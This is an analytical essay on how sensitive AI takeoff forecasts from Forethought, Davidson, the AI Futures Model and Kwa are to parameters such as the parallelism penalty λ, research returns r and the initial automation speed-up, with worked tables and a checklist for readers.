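After the initial jump, progress accelerates if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, then r = λα/β = 2λ, so progress accelerates when λ is above 0.5. Published values of λ fall on both sides of 0.5, so the choice of λ can determine whether the forecast includes an accelerating explosion.

The result changes if we hold r fixed and let β adjust. The table shows the pace of progress after software has doubled ten times, relative to the pace just after full automation, and leaves out any ceiling on software.

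| λ | r when β = 0.25 | Pace when β = 0.25 | Pace when r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.71 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.4 times | 1.54 times |

A statement that the forecast is or isn't sensitive to λ therefore means little unless the modeller also says what happened to β.

Forethought samples r and p (which is λα) independently because the best evidence is about r. Davidson and Houlden considered the objection that β and p are more fundamental, so it might be better to sample those and calculate r. They grant that a more sophisticated procedure is surely possible, but they are much less certain about the parameter values than about how to sample them.

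Holding r fixed works less well when α changes. If labour has a low weight, growing compute contributed more to past software progress, so Forethought's reduction of r for fixed chips should be larger. Drawing r and p independently ignores that connection.

Modellers can also check the values of β that the procedure implies. At the ends of Forethought's ranges, p = 0.15 with r = 3.6 gives a β of about 0.04, and p = 0.6 with r = 0.4 gives a β of 1.5. Software improvements hardly get harder to find when β is 0.04, while at 1.5 a research effort of constant size would make smaller and smaller absolute gains. A modeller who finds either result implausible has reason to reject that combination of draws, even if p and r each look reasonable separately.

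### How long ten doublings take

Forethought calls p less important than its other parameters. We can test this with its doubling-time rule and the following inputs:

- Software doubled every three months before full automation.
- Full automation makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes 11.4 days.
- r stays constant, and there is no ceiling within the first ten doublings.
- Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.

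Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good. At the old pace they would take two and a half years.

| Time for the first ten doublings | p = 0.15 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.6 | 159 days | 230 days | 536 days |
| r = 1.2 | 106 days | 98 days | 85 days |
| r = 2.5 | 88 days | 69 days | 47 days |

Near the median r of 1.2, the total depends less on p than on the initial speed-up. At the median, a fourfold change in p shortens the total by only about a fifth, while raising the initial speed-up from 2 to 32, the full range that Forethought considers, would shorten it from 392 days to about 25.

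The parallel penalty has much more effect when r is far from 1, and the direction of the effect can reverse. When r is 0.6, a milder penalty (a higher p) makes the ten doublings take longer. With r held fixed, a higher p implies a higher β, so the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the extra researchers can offset.

This test still leaves out some of λ's effect because it kept the initial speed-up at 8. Forethought draws the initial speed-up independently too, although its own formula makes the speed-up depend on λ and α. The next table adds these effects one at a time, using α = 0.5 and starting from the formula's speed-up of 15 instead of 8.

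| What λ is allowed to change | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only p, with r = 1.2 | 54 days | 52 days | 50 days |
| p and the initial speed-up, with r = 1.2 | 76 days | 52 days | 39 days |
| p, the initial speed-up and r, with β = 0.25 | 99 days | 52 days | 33 days |

In the first row, λ hardly matters. In the last row, the ten doublings take three times as long under the harshest penalty as under the mildest. The middle row is probably the fairest test for someone who accepts that the historical evidence is about r, and in that row λ changes the time by a factor of two.

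### What drives the headline probabilities

In its main results, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years do. It attributes half of recent AI progress to software and holds compute fixed, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

A very simple calculation gives almost the same answers as the full simulation. It assumes that progress jumps once, when AI takes over the research, and then continues at that faster pace. To get three years of AI progress in one year, software progress has to be at least six times as fast as before, and to get ten years, at least 20 times. With Forethought's range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up, the chance of at least 6 is 60% and the chance of at least 20 is 17%. The full simulation gives 57% and 18%.

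The match is partly luck, because some runs in the full simulation accelerate while others slow down or reach the ceiling, and over one year these effects roughly cancel. They don't cancel over four months. The simple calculation gives a 21% chance of three years of progress in four months and no chance of ten years, while the simulation gives 41% and 12%. The feedback from better AI to faster research therefore matters most for the fastest outcomes.

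Since the simple version fits the one-year results well, we can use it to estimate what would happen if λ and α affected the initial speed-up. When changing λ or α changes the formula's value of 15, we multiply Forethought's whole range in the table by the same factor. The last row keeps the median at 8 and widens the range.

| Change to the initial speed-up | At least 3 years in one year | At least 10 years in one year |
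|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 17% |
| λ = 0.4 | 48% | 5% |
| λ = 0.75 | 70% | 26% |
| α = 0.3 | 21% | 0% |
| α = 0.7 | Nearly 100% | 56% |
| Range of 1 to 64 | 57% | 28% |

These are rough figures, especially for ten years of progress, where a ceiling on software would often matter. But they suggest that plausible changes in λ could move the headline probabilities by about 10 percentage points, and changes in the weight on labour could move them much further. In the last row, the chance of an extreme outcome rises by more than half without any new evidence, just because the modeller has become less certain.

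Forethought also tests a variant in which AI gradually speeds up research over five years before fully automating it. The boost starts at 10% and grows to the same range of 2 to 32. Because this simulation starts earlier, when improvements are easier to find, Forethought raises the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and puts the ceiling three years' worth of progress further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten rises to 32%. Forethought presumes that the higher r and more distant ceiling explain this. If so, the chance of ten years of progress is quite sensitive to both.

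### Published sensitivity analyses

Other modellers have also tested how far their forecasts move when inputs change, but they mostly haven't varied λ. They forecast different things, so an input that matters a lot in one model can matter very little in another.

In a summary of his 2023 model for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson attributes the length of takeoff mainly to the gap in effective compute between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He considered any gap from about 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible. In a simplified version without AI automation, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes about eight years, and crossing a 100-fold gap takes two or three.

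The gap also interacts with other inputs. If powerful AI is easy to train, the gap is smaller, and companies can still devote a much larger share of the world's chips to their biggest training run. Most simulations in which takeoff lasts less than a year combine a smaller gap with this room to use more chips, or have AI already doing much of the research when takeoff starts. Changing one input at a time would miss these combinations.

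The main drivers Davidson describes don't include λ or the limit from experiment compute. He mentions the parallel penalty in a footnote about further details of the model. This shows what he emphasized, but it doesn't measure how much λ matters. The model's website ranks the parameters by importance, but Epoch AI describes that analysis as superficial.

The middle 80% of Davidson's simulated takeoffs lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. His personal range was wider, at 0.3 to 20 years, because the model left out sudden jumps in progress and delays in training and deploying AI, so a sensitivity analysis of the model can't measure their effects.

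In his METR note, Kwa singles out the AI Futures Model's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. One parameter sets whether each doubling of that length comes faster than the last. Kwa says changing it could move the forecast date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doesn't endorse this sensitivity, because he thinks task length is too poorly defined to determine the parameter.

A reader who experimented with the same parameter noticed that a small change also lengthened takeoff, the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. To find out why, one of the model's authors compared two ways of delaying the Automated Coder until around the start of 2040. In one, he slowed successive doublings of task length, and in the other, he lengthened the current doubling time. Takeoff lasted four years and two months in both cases. The parameter probably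 affects takeoff mainly by postponing it to a time when the company's chip supply is growing more slowly, although a slower rise in automation might also contribute.

Compute growth can therefore change the length of takeoff in this model even if nobody changes the compute term in the research equation. The author's method is also a good way to test other models because it separates an input's direct effect from the effect of starting later.

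Changing a model's structure can move its forecast as much as changing its inputs. The AI Futures Project says its December 2025 model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model. Much of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before coding is fully automated.

The clearest published test is the one Kwa ran on his own model. He varied one parameter at a time, drew the others from their usual ranges, and recorded the median year in which AI automates 99% of AI research. A higher β and a slower rise in automation as effective compute grows delayed that date the most, but neither alone pushed it past 2036 over most of its range. With β at 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, the median is 2034.

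The weight on labour relative to compute had only a modest effect in Kwa's model because compute keeps growing. Giving labour less weight gives compute more, and both are growing quickly, so research speeds up either way. This seems to contradict the ninefold difference in the first table, but in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed, so lowering labour's weight removes some of the feedback without replacing it. Kwa's result therefore isn't evidence that the compute term is unimportant for takeoff speed.

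Kwa also tested a fairly low range for labour's share of the total exponent, from 0.12 to 0.35. Forethought's median values imply a share above that range, at 0.375 if the parallel penalty applies only to copies and 0.5 if it applies to labour and compute together.

| Model | Inputs that matter most | Parallel exponent, λ | Compute term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Gap in effective compute, room for larger training runs | Not among the main drivers he describes | Not among the main drivers he describes |
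| Forethought | Initial speed-up, r, distance to the ceiling | "Less important", but varied only through p | Elasticity of substitution fixed at 1 |
| AI Futures Model | Trend in task length, research taste | Smaller effect than the compute ceiling in the example above | Moderate effect in the same example |
| Kwa's model | β, how quickly automation rises | Included in the labour exponent | Modest effect while compute is growing |

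### Whether the numbers look more certain than they are

Testing the inputs doesn't help much if their ranges are guesses. One reader of Forethought's paper objected that its forecast was far more detailed than the evidence behind it. For example, the paper estimated that better learning algorithms could improve on the human brain's efficiency by a factor of 3 to 30. The reader asked why the factor couldn't be 300 or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. The reader also complained that much of the evidence for the initial speed-up came from asking five people at AI companies to guess, and that the paper didn't justify its estimate of the parallel penalty.

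The reader worried most that many people would see a long paper with equations and a simulation, wouldn't spend hours checking the inputs, and would conclude that researchers know much more about takeoff than they do.

Davidson replied that the model was very simple, with only four lines of code at its centre. The paper was long because it estimated each input in several ways. He thought running a simulation improved the forecast, since it showed what the assumptions implied and let other people substitute their own. He also pointed out that the paper rounded its results and repeatedly warned readers not to trust the exact numbers.

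He accepted part of the criticism, though. He agreed that the distance to the ceiling was especially speculative, that he had probably understated the uncertainty about it, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. He added some warnings to the paper and removed the word "exactly" from the description of what he was trying to forecast.

Another reader argued that a result can't be more accurate than its worst input, so an informal guess would be better. Davidson answered that this would be a problem for a model with many noisy inputs interacting in complicated ways, but that the effects of his inputs were easy to follow. The simple calculation above supports him, since anyone can reproduce the one-year results from the range for the initial speed-up. But it also supports the first reader, because that range is mostly a judgement and the headline probabilities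 are little more than a restatement of it.

The evidence for λ is thin, as the first reader said. An equation is still useful because it shows that large uncertainty about λ makes little difference to some results, such as the time for ten doublings when r is close to 1. An informal guess about takeoff would also involve an assumption about λ, but nobody could test how much that assumption mattered.

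### Checks for a reader

Anyone judging a takeoff forecast can ask a few questions without rerunning the model:

- When λ changes, does β stay fixed, or does r?
- Does a change in λ or α also change the initial speed-up?
- Has the modeller tried an elasticity of substitution below 1, or only varied the weights in Cobb-Douglas?
- Does the supply of chips keep growing? If it does, a small effect from the weight on labour tells us little about an explosion on fixed chips.
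- Does the test measure when automation arrives, or how fast progress goes afterwards?
- How much do the extreme probabilities change if the range for the most speculative input becomes twice as wide?
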